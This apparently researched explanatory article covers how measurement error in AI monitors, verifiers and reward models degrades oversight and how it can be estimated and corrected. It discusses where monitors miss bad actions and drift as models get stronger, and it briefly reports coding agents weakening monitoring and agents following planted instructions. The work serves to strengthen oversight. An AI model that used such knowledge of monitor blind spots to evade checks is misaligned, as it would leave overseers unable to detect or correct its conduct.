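# How Errors in AI Monitors and Reward Models Degrade Oversight, and How Far They Can Be Corrected

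## Monitors and reward models as imperfect measurements

Companies that build and run AI systems use other AI models to check them. A monitor reads what a coding agent did and flags actions that look harmful. A verifier accepts or rejects an answer, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. A reward model scores text, and training then pushes a system towards text that scores highly. Humans and ordinary programs do similar work, as when reviewers read logs or test suites check software patches. All of these are overseers, meaning models, programs or people whose assessments of an AI system's behaviour are used to make decisions.

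The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of one of its reports, lists what overseers can examine: a system's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), its written chain of thought, its actions in the outside world and the messages that AI agents send each other. To decide well, an overseer needs to know the true state, such as whether the action was harmful, whether the answer was correct or how good the text was. Nobody observes the true state directly, so the overseer produces a reading of it, which is sometimes wrong, and bases the decision on that reading.

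Statisticians have studied imperfect measurements for over a century, mostly in medicine and the social sciences. For example, the reading might be a person's answers to a diet questionnaire, while the true state is what they actually eat. Many of the statisticians' findings apply to AI oversight, but some depend on assumptions that often don't hold for AI overseers.

A reading from a monitor or reward model can be used in four ways, and the same error does different damage in each. A developer may use readings to estimate how often an agent misbehaves, for example over a month of logs, in which case false alarms and misses partly cancel out. Someone may use a reading to decide a single case, such as whether to halt an agent that a monitor has just flagged, and then no other error offsets a mistake. A developer may use a reward model to pick the best of sixteen draft answers, which favours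 drafts whose scores happen to be too high. Readings may also be used to train a model, which can then learn to produce outputs that the overseer mistakenly rates well.

### Yes-or-no readings

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 actions by an agent, of which 100 are in fact bad. Every action falls into one of four cells.

| | Action is bad (100) | Action is fine (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | True positive: 80 | False positive (false alarm): 45 |
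| Monitor passes it | False negative (miss): 20 | True negative: 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the overseer marks positive. The monitor flags 80 of the 100 bad actions, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its false negative rate is 0.20. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the overseer marks negative. The monitor marks 855 of the 900 fine actions negative, so its specificity is 0.95 and its false positive rate is 0.05. Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true state, so in principle they do not change when bad actions become rarer or more common.

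Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or 0.75 for this monitor. It is easier to think of J as the difference between the probability of flagging a bad action, here 0.80, and the probability of flagging a fine one, here 0.05. A perfect overseer has a J of 1. An overseer that flags at random has a J of 0, however often it flags, because it is equally likely to flag good and bad actions.

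A positive J is a weak requirement. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested language models as judges of whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. The smallest model accepted 78.6% of the answers that did not agree, and its two error rates summed to 0.908, giving a J of about 0.09. Its verdicts carried some information, because it was still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, but few people would want to act on a single verdict.

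J also doesn't measure whether a judge's errors are mostly lenient or mostly strict. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu built the answers from parts, so it was known in advance which checklist items each answer contained. The judge was wrong in 4.72% of its verdicts. It credited 10.4% of the items that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all of its errors were lenient, so a pass mark that relied on its verdicts would let through too many answers.

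For a count, the two error rates combine in a simple way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation, which in the terms used here is:

flag rate = J × base rate + (1 − specificity)

The base rate is the true share of positive cases. For the monitor above, it is 10%, so the flag rate is 0.75 × 10% + 5% = 12.5%, or 125 flags in 1,000 actions. Solving the relation for the base rate gives the usual correction for prevalence.

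### Two meanings of "positive"

The word "positive" causes real confusion, because it depends on what the overseer is looking for. A monitor looks for bad behaviour, so its positive is a flag. A verifier looks for correct answers, so its positive is an acceptance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses "positive" in the verifier's sense, and one of its examples is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The same judge looks different when its job is to flag wrong answers:

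| | As a verifier (positive = accepts) | As a monitor (positive = flags) |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a wrong answer through | False positive, 30% | False negative, 30% |
| Turns a right answer away | False negative, 10% | False positive, 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A verifier's false positive corresponds to a monitor's miss, because both let something bad through. A high false positive rate in a monitor mostly wastes reviewers' time, but in a verifier that supplies training rewards, it means the model is rewarded for wrong answers. J is the same whichever class is called positive, which is one reason it recurs in the theory of training on noisy rewards.

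### Numerical readings and attenuation

Many overseers return a number. The standard starting point, the classical error model, treats the reading as the truth plus independent noise:

W = X + U

The reading W is the true quantity X plus an error U, which averages zero and is unrelated to X and everything else in the analysis. Suppose X is an incident's true severity and W is a monitor's score for it. A company wants to know how much more an incident costs for each extra point of severity. The true relation is Y = a + βX + e, where Y is the cost, β is the increase the company wants to know, and e is everything else that affects the cost. The company has only the scores, not the true severities, so it fits a line that predicts Y from W.

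The least-squares slope of that line is the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. The noise U has no connection with cost, so the covariance is the same as it would be for true severity, namely β × Var(X). The variance is larger than it would be, because the noise adds to it: Var(W) = Var(X) + Var(U). Hence:

estimated slope = β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

The fraction is the reliability ratio, the variance of the true quantity divided by the variance of its reading. It lies between 0 and 1, so the estimated slope shrinks towards zero, which is called attenuation. If severity and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If a point of severity truly costs $10,000, the company will estimate $5,000.

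Noise spreads out the scores without spreading out the costs. An incident that scores 2 points above average does so partly because it is severe and partly because noise raised its score. If severity and noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, its true severity is on average only 1 point above the mean, and its cost is 10 above the mean rather than the 20 its score alone would suggest. For the same reason, the true value of the top-scoring output among many is on average closer to the mean than its score suggests.

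The size of the effect depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of the true values. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2026) calculates that noise one-tenth the size of the true spread reduces the slope by about 1%, noise one-third the size reduces it by 10%, and noise of equal size halves it. Ting also trained a small neural network on noisy inputs to test whether a more flexible model would avoid the shrinkage. Its predictions shrank along the same curve as those of a straight-line fit, and a standard penalty on large weights made no difference.

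An overseer's reliability therefore depends on the cases it reads. If the monitor's noise still has a standard deviation of 1 but the severity of the incidents has a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is 0.9. For near-identical incidents, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.2. Zhu found the same dependence in a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently checklist items rank a set of answers. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed from one another. On the real answers, it was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and error-free verdicts.

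Attenuation already affects research that uses language models to score text. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, reanalysed a study in which a model had scored over half a million German parliamentary speeches on how typical each was of women's language. They split the data, scored each part separately and used one score to correct for the noise in the other. For most outcomes, the estimated effect of the language score grew by 50 to 100%. The correction assumes that errors in the separate scores are unrelated, which they name as its main limitation.

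A more basic worry is that the classical model may not apply to reward models. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) points out that the model assumes a quantity with its own scale, such as blood pressure. A reward score has no natural unit, so "noise with a standard deviation of 1" means nothing until someone ties the score to outside judgements. The true value behind the score may also not exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the usual training method assumes that each annotator has a preference between two responses and that the annotation task captures it, although some annotators may have no prior preference to report. In that case, X is undefined and there is no reliability ratio to estimate.

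### Noise in the outcome, and why more data may not help

Now suppose the severity score is the outcome. The company runs an experiment to find out whether internet access makes an agent's incidents more severe, and compares average scores with and without access. The scores are as noisy as before, but the errors average out to zero in each group, so the difference between the two averages is right on average. The noise only makes it less precise. If severity varies with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the extra noise doubles the variance, and the company needs twice as many incidents for the same precision.

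More data repairs that loss, but it doesn't reduce attenuation, because the formula for the slope doesn't depend on sample size. With a hundred incidents the company will get an estimate around 5, and with a million it will get almost exactly 5, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value of 10. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that large samples compensate for measurement error as the first of five myths in epidemiology.

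The reassuring result about outcomes holds for classical noise, which a yes-or-no flag cannot have. The monitor can only err downwards on a bad action and upwards on a fine one, so its error depends on the action's true category. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) makes this point about misclassified categories in general, and concludes that the classical formulas need not apply. Suppose two agents misbehave in 10% and 30% of their actions. The monitor from the table flags 12.5% and 27.5%. The difference in flag rates is the true difference multiplied by J, which is 0.75 here, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 15. Purely random misclassification therefore shrinks a comparison, even though the flag is the outcome.

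### Berkson error

The classical model has a mirror image, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson. In it the truth equals the reading plus independent noise:

X = W + U

The two equations look similar, but in this one the error is unrelated to the reading, and the true value varies around the reading. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the typical case, in which researchers assign everyone in a group the group's average exposure and individuals vary around that average. A monitor that gave each action the average severity for its type of task would have Berkson error. More importantly, a well-calibrated prediction also has Berkson error. If the incidents that a monitor scores at 3 have an average severity of 3, and the same holds for every other score, then the true severities vary around each score without being higher or lower on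 average.

Berkson error does not bias the slope. The covariance of W and X equals Var(W) in this case, so the covariance of W and Y is β × Var(W), and dividing by Var(W) gives β. The two kinds of error can be distinguished by variance. According to *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013), a reading varies more than the truth under classical error and less under Berkson error.

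This suggests a way to correct attenuation. In the severity example, the best guess at an incident's true severity is half its score (measured from the average). If the company halves every score and fits the line again, the slope doubles from 5 to 10. Epidemiologists call this regression calibration. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) explains that it works because it replaces classical error with Berkson error, and describes the conditions it requires. The calibration has to fit the population under study. If the agent changes and severity now has a standard deviation of 2, the right multiplier is 4/5, and halving the scores would overcorrect. The calibration and the final analysis must also adjust for the same variables. In the paper's study of potassium and high blood pressure, using dietary supplement use in the calibration but leaving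 it out of the final analysis moved the estimated odds ratio from 0.76 to 0.90, much closer to no effect.

A calibrated prediction can safely be used as the predictor in a regression but not as the outcome, whereas a reading with classical error can safely be used as the outcome but not as the predictor. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) shows that replacing the real outcome with least-squares predictions multiplies the slope by R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. Suppose internet access truly raises severity by 1 point. The raw scores would show a rise of 1 point, but the calibrated scores, which are halved, would show a rise of 0.5. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) reports the same problem in satellite-based estimates of household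 wealth, where predictions that had shrunk towards the average understated the effect of aid programmes in the same proportion. Whether a company should calibrate its severity scores therefore depends on how it will use them.

### Random, systematic and differential error

The formulas so far concern random error, which, given the true state, does not depend on the case or the output. An annotator who knows the right answer but occasionally clicks the wrong button makes this kind of error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) produced such errors deliberately by taking a dataset of human choices between pairs of responses and swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a fixed share of pairs, selected at random.

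Systematic error depends on some property of the case or the output. In the same experiment, swapping half the labels left no information in the data about which response was better, and the reward model trained on them ranked responses partly by length. The correlation between score and length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels. Random error in the labels had thus caused systematic error in the reward model. Zhu's judge also erred systematically, with 25 of its 85 errors on 5 of 130 checklist lines.

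Differential error is error whose rate differs between the groups or models being compared. A reward model that favours length does little harm to a comparison between two chatbots that write equally long answers, but it distorts the comparison considerably when one is wordier. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed language models, shows how much classifiers can disagree about one particular model. It relabelled its conversations with a second classifier, WildGuard, which changed the label on 82% of the GPT-4o-mini conversations that the main judge had marked as positive. GPT-4o-mini was the outlier, which the paper links to its many soft refusals. Neither classifier is ground truth, but at least one of them was wrong about each conversation whose label changed.

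A threshold can create differential error where none existed. Suppose an action counts as bad if its severity exceeds 2, and a monitor flags scores above 2, with the same noise as before for every agent. If one agent's harmless actions all have severity 0 and another's all have severity 1, the monitor will wrongly flag about 2% of the first agent's harmless actions and 16% of the second's, because the second agent's are closer to the threshold.

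The decision itself can also change the measurement error. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined an algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra care and used medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Among patients without high need, costs wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those outside the programme and 64% of those enrolled, probably because closer supervision itself generates costs. The false negative rate was 39% outside the programme and 13% among enrolled patients. J was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.24 and 0.23, so J alone would not have revealed the problem. But if 20% of each group truly had high need, the cost measure would have classified 42% of patients outside the programme and 69% of enrolled patients as high need. Similarly, an agent watched more closely after a first flag could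 look worse if the watching itself produces more material to flag.

### Which way the bias runs

Measurement error can bias a result away from zero, as in the last example, where it created a gap of 27 points when the true gap was zero. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* describes the belief that error always biases results towards zero, and so makes any finding conservative, as a common misconception even for non-differential error, which affects all groups alike. The direction of the bias depends on which variable is mismeasured, its type, and whether errors in different variables are correlated.

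Correlated errors can create an apparent relationship where none exists, a particular risk when one model does all the scoring. Suppose a judge rates incidents for severity and concealment, which are in truth unrelated, and the noise in each score is as large as the true spread. If an irrelevant feature of the writing style pushes both scores up, giving their errors a correlation of 0.5, the fitted slope between the scores will be 0.25 even though the true slope is zero.

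Noise in a variable that an analyst only adjusts for can also mislead. Suppose cost depends only on task difficulty, rising by 10 per point, and a new agent gets tasks that are 1 point harder on average. Its average cost will then be 10 higher. Adjusting with a difficulty score of reliability 0.5 removes only 5 of that gap, and the remaining 5 will appear to be caused by the agent.

Even random misclassification of a single yes-or-no predictor can inflate a result if the analyst compares group averages. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains the mechanism for health data, and it works the same way across deployments of an AI agent. Suppose 10% of actions are bad in one deployment and 30% in another, with average incident costs of 10 and 30. Each percentage point of bad actions then corresponds to 1 unit of cost. The monitor from the table reports 12.5% and 27.5%, while the costs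 are unchanged, so the apparent cost per point rises to 20/15, or 1.33, which is the true value divided by J.

Attenuation describes the average over many repetitions of a study. Van Smeden and colleagues note that the estimate from any one noisy dataset may be too large, and that people who report only statistically significant results will tend to report these overestimates. They advise against making claims about even the direction of the bias without correcting for the error or analysing it quantitatively. AI evaluators can't rely on the common defence that a noisy judge can only have made the gap between two models look smaller unless the judge misreads both models alike. To check that, they need trusted labels for each model separately.

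## Measuring an overseer's error rates

The calculations so far treated sensitivity and specificity as known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from a calibration set, which consists of cases that each have an overseer's reading and a gold label. A gold label is a trusted judgement of the true state, usually from careful human review. The developer first decides what counts as one case, then draws cases from the traffic the overseer will face and has reviewers label them. The developer next estimates both error rates, with their uncertainty, and fixes a threshold for raising a flag. Finally, the developer runs a test on cases not used in the earlier steps.

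### Choosing the unit and the cases

A monitor may score every action of a coding agent, while the people who respond to its flags deal with whole sessions. If the monitor flags 5% of harmless actions and a session contains ten of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, provided the errors are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if the monitor flags every action in the sessions where false alarms occur, and 50% if no session has more than one false alarm. A developer who needs the per-session rate therefore has to measure it on whole sessions.

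The choice of unit also determines how much evidence there is. In one of Gao's tests, a browser agent's runs produced 2,237 scored moments, but these came from repeated runs of a small set of task templates, and only 28 templates supplied clean cases. Whatever misleads the monitor in one run of a task tends to recur in other runs, so the sample size in the formulas below is the number of independent units, not the number of log entries.

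The cases should come from the same agent, tools and kinds of task that the overseer will judge in use, but they don't need to contain the same share of bad behaviour. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that its correction still works when the calibration set has a different share of bad cases from the data being evaluated, as long as the overseer's error rates on good cases and on bad cases are the same in both sets. A developer can therefore add bad cases, but they have to resemble the real ones. Testing an overseer on three hundred crude attacks reveals little about its miss rate for subtle ones. Miss rates can differ even between kinds of real misbehaviour, as they do for the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

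The best way to divide labels between positive and negative cases depends on their use. For estimating a base rate, the same paper suggests first labelling about ten cases of each type to get rough error rates, then labelling roughly (1/p − 1) × √κ negative cases per positive case. Here p is the share of all cases that the overseer marks positive, and κ is its false positive rate divided by its false negative rate. The monitor in the previous section flags 12.5% of actions and has error rates of 5% and 20%, so the rule gives 7 × 0.5, or 3.5 fine actions for every bad one. This split suits a base rate estimate because fine actions are so common that false alarms on them add most of the uncertainty. For measuring how often the monitor misses an attack, far more of the labels should go to bad cases.

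### How many labels are enough

A monitor that catches all 300 of a set of known bad cases could still have a miss rate above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. The result therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, when there are no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

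| To support an error rate below | Independent cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three misses would raise it to about 2.6%.

The same arithmetic limits how strictly a developer can set a threshold. Suppose a monitor gives each session a score, and the developer wants to flag at most 5% of clean sessions. One way is to score 59 clean sessions and flag only sessions that score above the highest of them. This fails only if all 59 fall below the score that exactly 5% of clean sessions exceed, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Otherwise the threshold is above that score, and the false positive rate is below 5%. With 58 sessions the chance of failure would be 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence. For a 10% limit, 29 sessions are enough.

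With the minimum of 59 clean sessions, a threshold set at the highest score will on average flag only 1 clean session in 60. That is much less than the 5% allowed, and a threshold that high lets more bad sessions through. A larger calibration set permits a lower threshold with the same guarantee. Gao had 372 clean cases, for example, and a threshold at the twelfth-highest score was enough to certify that at most 5% of clean cases would be flagged.

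### Why misses are harder to measure

Bad cases are usually much harder to find than clean ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 transcripts of coding agents and found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset. At that rate, reviewers would have to label about 60 randomly chosen sessions to find 59 clean ones, but nearly 15,800 to find 300 bad ones. The 1.9% figure comes from judges built for the study, so it depends on their errors.

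Labelling only the sessions that a monitor flags saves effort, but it cannot show how many bad sessions the monitor misses. Suppose 190 of 10,000 sessions are bad, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 152 bad sessions and about 490 fine ones. Reviewers who read all the flagged sessions learn that roughly a quarter of the flags are right, which helps in planning their work. But they would have confirmed the same 152 bad sessions if the monitor had missed 1,700 instead of 38. Calculating sensitivity from these labels alone gives 100%, because every session labelled bad is one the monitor caught. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

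The remedy is to label a random sample of the sessions that the monitor passed. In this example it passes about 9,360, including 38 bad ones, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about four misses. That result is compatible with a true share of bad sessions between 0.1% and 1.0%, or 10 to 96 misses in all, which puts the estimated sensitivity between 61% and 94%. The range is still wide after more than 1,600 labels, but it rules out the monitor that misses 1,700 bad sessions.

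*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review tens of millions of its coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal attacks, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Human reviewers saw only interactions that looked problematic, partly to protect employees' privacy. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure false negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and simulated attacks.

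The company reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees raised separately. This is evidence of how often the monitor misses incidents, because the employees' reports did not depend on it. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. Twenty-nine would be enough to support a miss rate below 10%, but only for misbehaviour that employees notice, which is probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, although OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real deployment in several respects.

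Planting cases is the practical way to get hundreds of known bad examples, and random audits of real traffic show whether the planted cases are typical. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists both among the ways the company evaluates its newer monitoring system. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

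### Freezing the threshold and testing it

Once the developer has chosen a threshold, the whole overseer has to stay fixed, including the prompt and any code that processes the outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit of widely used programs for checking mathematics answers. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct rewrites of the reference answers. A developer who changes the configuration after calibration in effect has a new verifier with unknown error rates.

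Gao carried out the full procedure on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The study separates three things that can go wrong, which it treats as gates that a monitor must pass. The first is support, meaning enough independent clean cases to certify a threshold. Separation means that the cases the probe is looking for mostly score above that threshold. Transport means that the false positive rate holds up on new data. Gao applied the gates in four settings, with these results for the probes used alone:

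| What the probe predicts | Clean calibration cases | AUROC | Caught at 5% threshold | Caught at 10% threshold | Actual false positives at 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.94 | 50% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 8.7% |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.80 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
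| Whether a browser agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

AUROC, which researchers often report as the measure of a probe's quality, is the chance that a randomly chosen target case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It averages over all thresholds, whereas an alarm with few false positives uses only the highest ones. On AgentDojo, a second version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe.

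On AgentDojo, the false positive rate certified for the 10% threshold did not hold on the test cases. An agent read tool outputs that contained an attacker's instructions, and the probe predicted whether the agent would follow them. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe run scored above the threshold. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 clean calibration scores, which certified a false positive rate of at most 8.9% with 95% confidence. The probe raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 test cases (18.67%, with a 95% interval from 10.6% to 29.3%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%. The two sets used the same agent, code and benchmark, and differed only in the users' tasks.

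An overall error rate can also hide a problem in one kind of task. In the same test, a monitor that read the agent's text had a false positive rate of 2.7% at its 5% threshold. Both false positives came from tasks involving the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

Gao could not test separation or transport for the browser agent. With 23 clean calibration cases, the lowest certifiable false positive rate was 12.2%, so Gao set no threshold at either level. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, so Gao warns against reporting its zero false positives as a success.

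The study shows that a properly certified threshold can still produce errors at twice the permitted rate on new tasks, and that only fresh data will reveal this. It doesn't show that probes fail in general. The AgentDojo test used one small agent and one type of attack, and its 38 unsafe cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. For high-stakes requests, adding the probe to a text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%.

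Fresh test data must also not repeat content from the training data. In the refusal setting, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the published training set. Gao repeated the analysis on the 762 unseen requests, and detection at the 5% threshold fell only from 72% to 71%, so the overlap had little effect on the measured detection rate in that case.

### When measured rates stop applying

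AgentDojo shows that error rates vary with the tasks, and they can also change when the system under oversight becomes more capable. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas a model's outputs keep changing during training. In their clearest evidence of drift, one verifier's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answer generator got stronger.

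That figure comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics problems, the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its Youden's J on that model's work would be only 0.17. To keep the comparison fair, the study used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern, in general knowledge and verbal reasoning as well as mathematics.

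This is probably because strong and weak models make different mistakes. Weak models contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface-level errors, it found fewer in solutions from stronger generators. On those solutions, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved results little more than using a model with 7 billion parameters.

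The verifier's specificity depended on who wrote the wrong answers, which breaks the condition that allows a calibration set to have a different base rate from real traffic. Sensitivity similarly depended on the difficulty of the problems. Verifiers rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, according to the survey's summary of the same study. They often worked out their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems that solution was more often wrong. A calibration set made of easy problems would therefore make a verifier's sensitivity look much too high.

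The experiment compared different generators at one point in time rather than following one model through training, so Gupta and Joshi treat drift during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer to check against. They recommend that researchers report both error rates, or J with an interval, on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a deployed monitor, the equivalent is to label a new sample whenever the agent, its tools or its tasks change. Acting on the monitor's flags can also change the error rates, as Guerdan and colleagues found for patients enrolled in extra care. Cases that received closer scrutiny after a flag therefore need separate estimates.

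Changing the unit has the same effect as changing the traffic. When Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results with one run per case instead of ten and recalibrated for single runs, the false positive rate at the 10% threshold fell from 20% to 12% for a monitor that combined the probe with text. At the 5% level, only four of the ten possible single-run versions had enough clean cases to certify any threshold.

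### Errors in the gold labels

All of these estimates assume that the gold labels are right, but often some are wrong. Gupta and Joshi collect several examples. The reference solutions are wrong for 11% of HumanEval, a standard programming test, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on steps in mathematical reasoning. One study gathered a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as mislabelled training data, but 16.4% of them were correct.

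Small labelling errors do the most damage when bad behaviour is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 190 of them bad, suppose reviewers label every session but wrongly mark 1% of the fine ones as bad. That adds 98 sessions to the "bad" group. The monitor correctly passes nearly all of them, but they are counted as misses, so its measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 54%. Before trusting a high miss rate, a developer should have a second reviewer check the apparent misses.

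The same effect could account for part of the fall that Zhou and colleagues measured. Suppose an answer key wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers. These would make up 2% of the answers marked wrong for a model that is right half the time, but 28% for a model that is right 95% of the time. A verifier that correctly accepts them gets a lower measured specificity, so one with a true specificity of 0.68 would appear to have 0.67 on the weaker model and 0.49 on the stronger. For errors in the key alone to lower the figure to 0.17, the key would have to reject about 16% of correct answers. An error rate that high seems unlikely, because Zhou and colleagues used a language model to catch correct answers that their checking program had rejected.

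Labelling errors can also make an overseer look more accurate than it is, if reviewers make the same mistakes as it does. Suppose reviewers overlook half of the monitor's 38 misses because the agent hid its actions well. Those 19 sessions no longer count as bad, and the measured sensitivity rises to 89%. Reviewers who see the monitor's verdict before giving their own are especially likely to repeat its mistakes, so they should label without seeing it. Rechecking only the cases where reviewer and monitor disagree misses the sessions that both wrongly passed, so some rechecks should go to randomly chosen cases where they agree. Statistical methods can estimate error rates from several overseers without gold labels, but these estimates are also inaccurate when the overseers share mistakes.

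## Combining several overseers

A second monitor costs much less than careful human review. It can catch bad actions that the first one missed, and the monitors' pattern of agreement can indicate how accurate each is, even without gold labels. Both benefits depend on the monitors making independent mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

### Two scores for the same case

Suppose two monitors score the severity of every incident, and each score equals the true severity X plus that monitor's own error:

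W₁ = X + U₁ and W₂ = X + U₂

If the errors are independent of each other and of the severity, the scores move together only because both follow the true severity, so their covariance is Var(X). If the errors also have equal variance, then:

correlation of W₁ and W₂ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

This is the reliability ratio. In the earlier example, where severity and noise have the same spread, the two scores will correlate at 0.5. The company can divide its estimate of $5,000 per point of severity by 0.5 to get the true $10,000.

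The second score can also serve as an instrument for the first. An instrument is a variable that is correlated with the true quantity but uncorrelated with the error in the reading and with anything else that affects the outcome. The company divides the covariance of W₂ and cost, which is β × Var(X), by the covariance of W₂ and W₁, which is Var(X), and gets β. This works even if one monitor is noisier than the other.

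Both corrections fail if the monitors share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the errors of the two severity monitors were that similar, their scores would correlate at 0.885 and look nearly free of noise. Either correction would then raise the estimate from $5,000 to only about $5,650.

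Analysts usually standardise scores that have no natural unit, such as reward scores, to a standard deviation of 1. This removes the extra spread that noise adds and so changes the size of the attenuation. In the example, the slope per standard deviation of the score is $7,070, while the true slope per standard deviation of severity is $10,000. Dividing by the correlation, or using an instrument, gives $14,140, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Dividing by the square root of the correlation instead gives the true slope.

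Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, derive this result and apply it to a survey that measured political knowledge with four factual questions. They estimated how strongly knowledge predicts the belief that voting is a duty. The slope was 0.42 without correction, 1.27 with an ordinary instrument and 0.62 with their own method. With the method of composition, an analyst draws many plausible values for each person's knowledge, fits a regression to each set and averages the results. These draws are noisier than the best single estimate, and the slope fell to 0.20. The true slope in the survey is unknown, but in simulations with a known slope, both the ordinary instrument and the method of composition were more biased than no correction.

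Their method needs two scores with independent errors, which they get by splitting the questions in half. A developer could split a judge's checklist the same way, but if one model fills in both halves, its errors on the two may well be correlated.

### Error rates without gold labels

For yes-or-no readings, the aim is to recover each overseer's sensitivity and specificity. When two monitors check the same actions, every action falls into one of four cells: both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If the base rate is π, the share in the first cell is:

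both flag = π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

Se and Sp are the monitors' sensitivities and specificities. The other cells have similar formulas. Multiplying the two sensitivities assumes that the monitors are independent given the true state, meaning that among bad actions, a flag from one monitor makes a flag from the other no more likely.

The four shares add up to 1, so they give only three independent equations for five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the base rate). Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by adding a second population with a different base rate. This adds three equations but only one unknown, the second base rate, making six equations for six unknowns.

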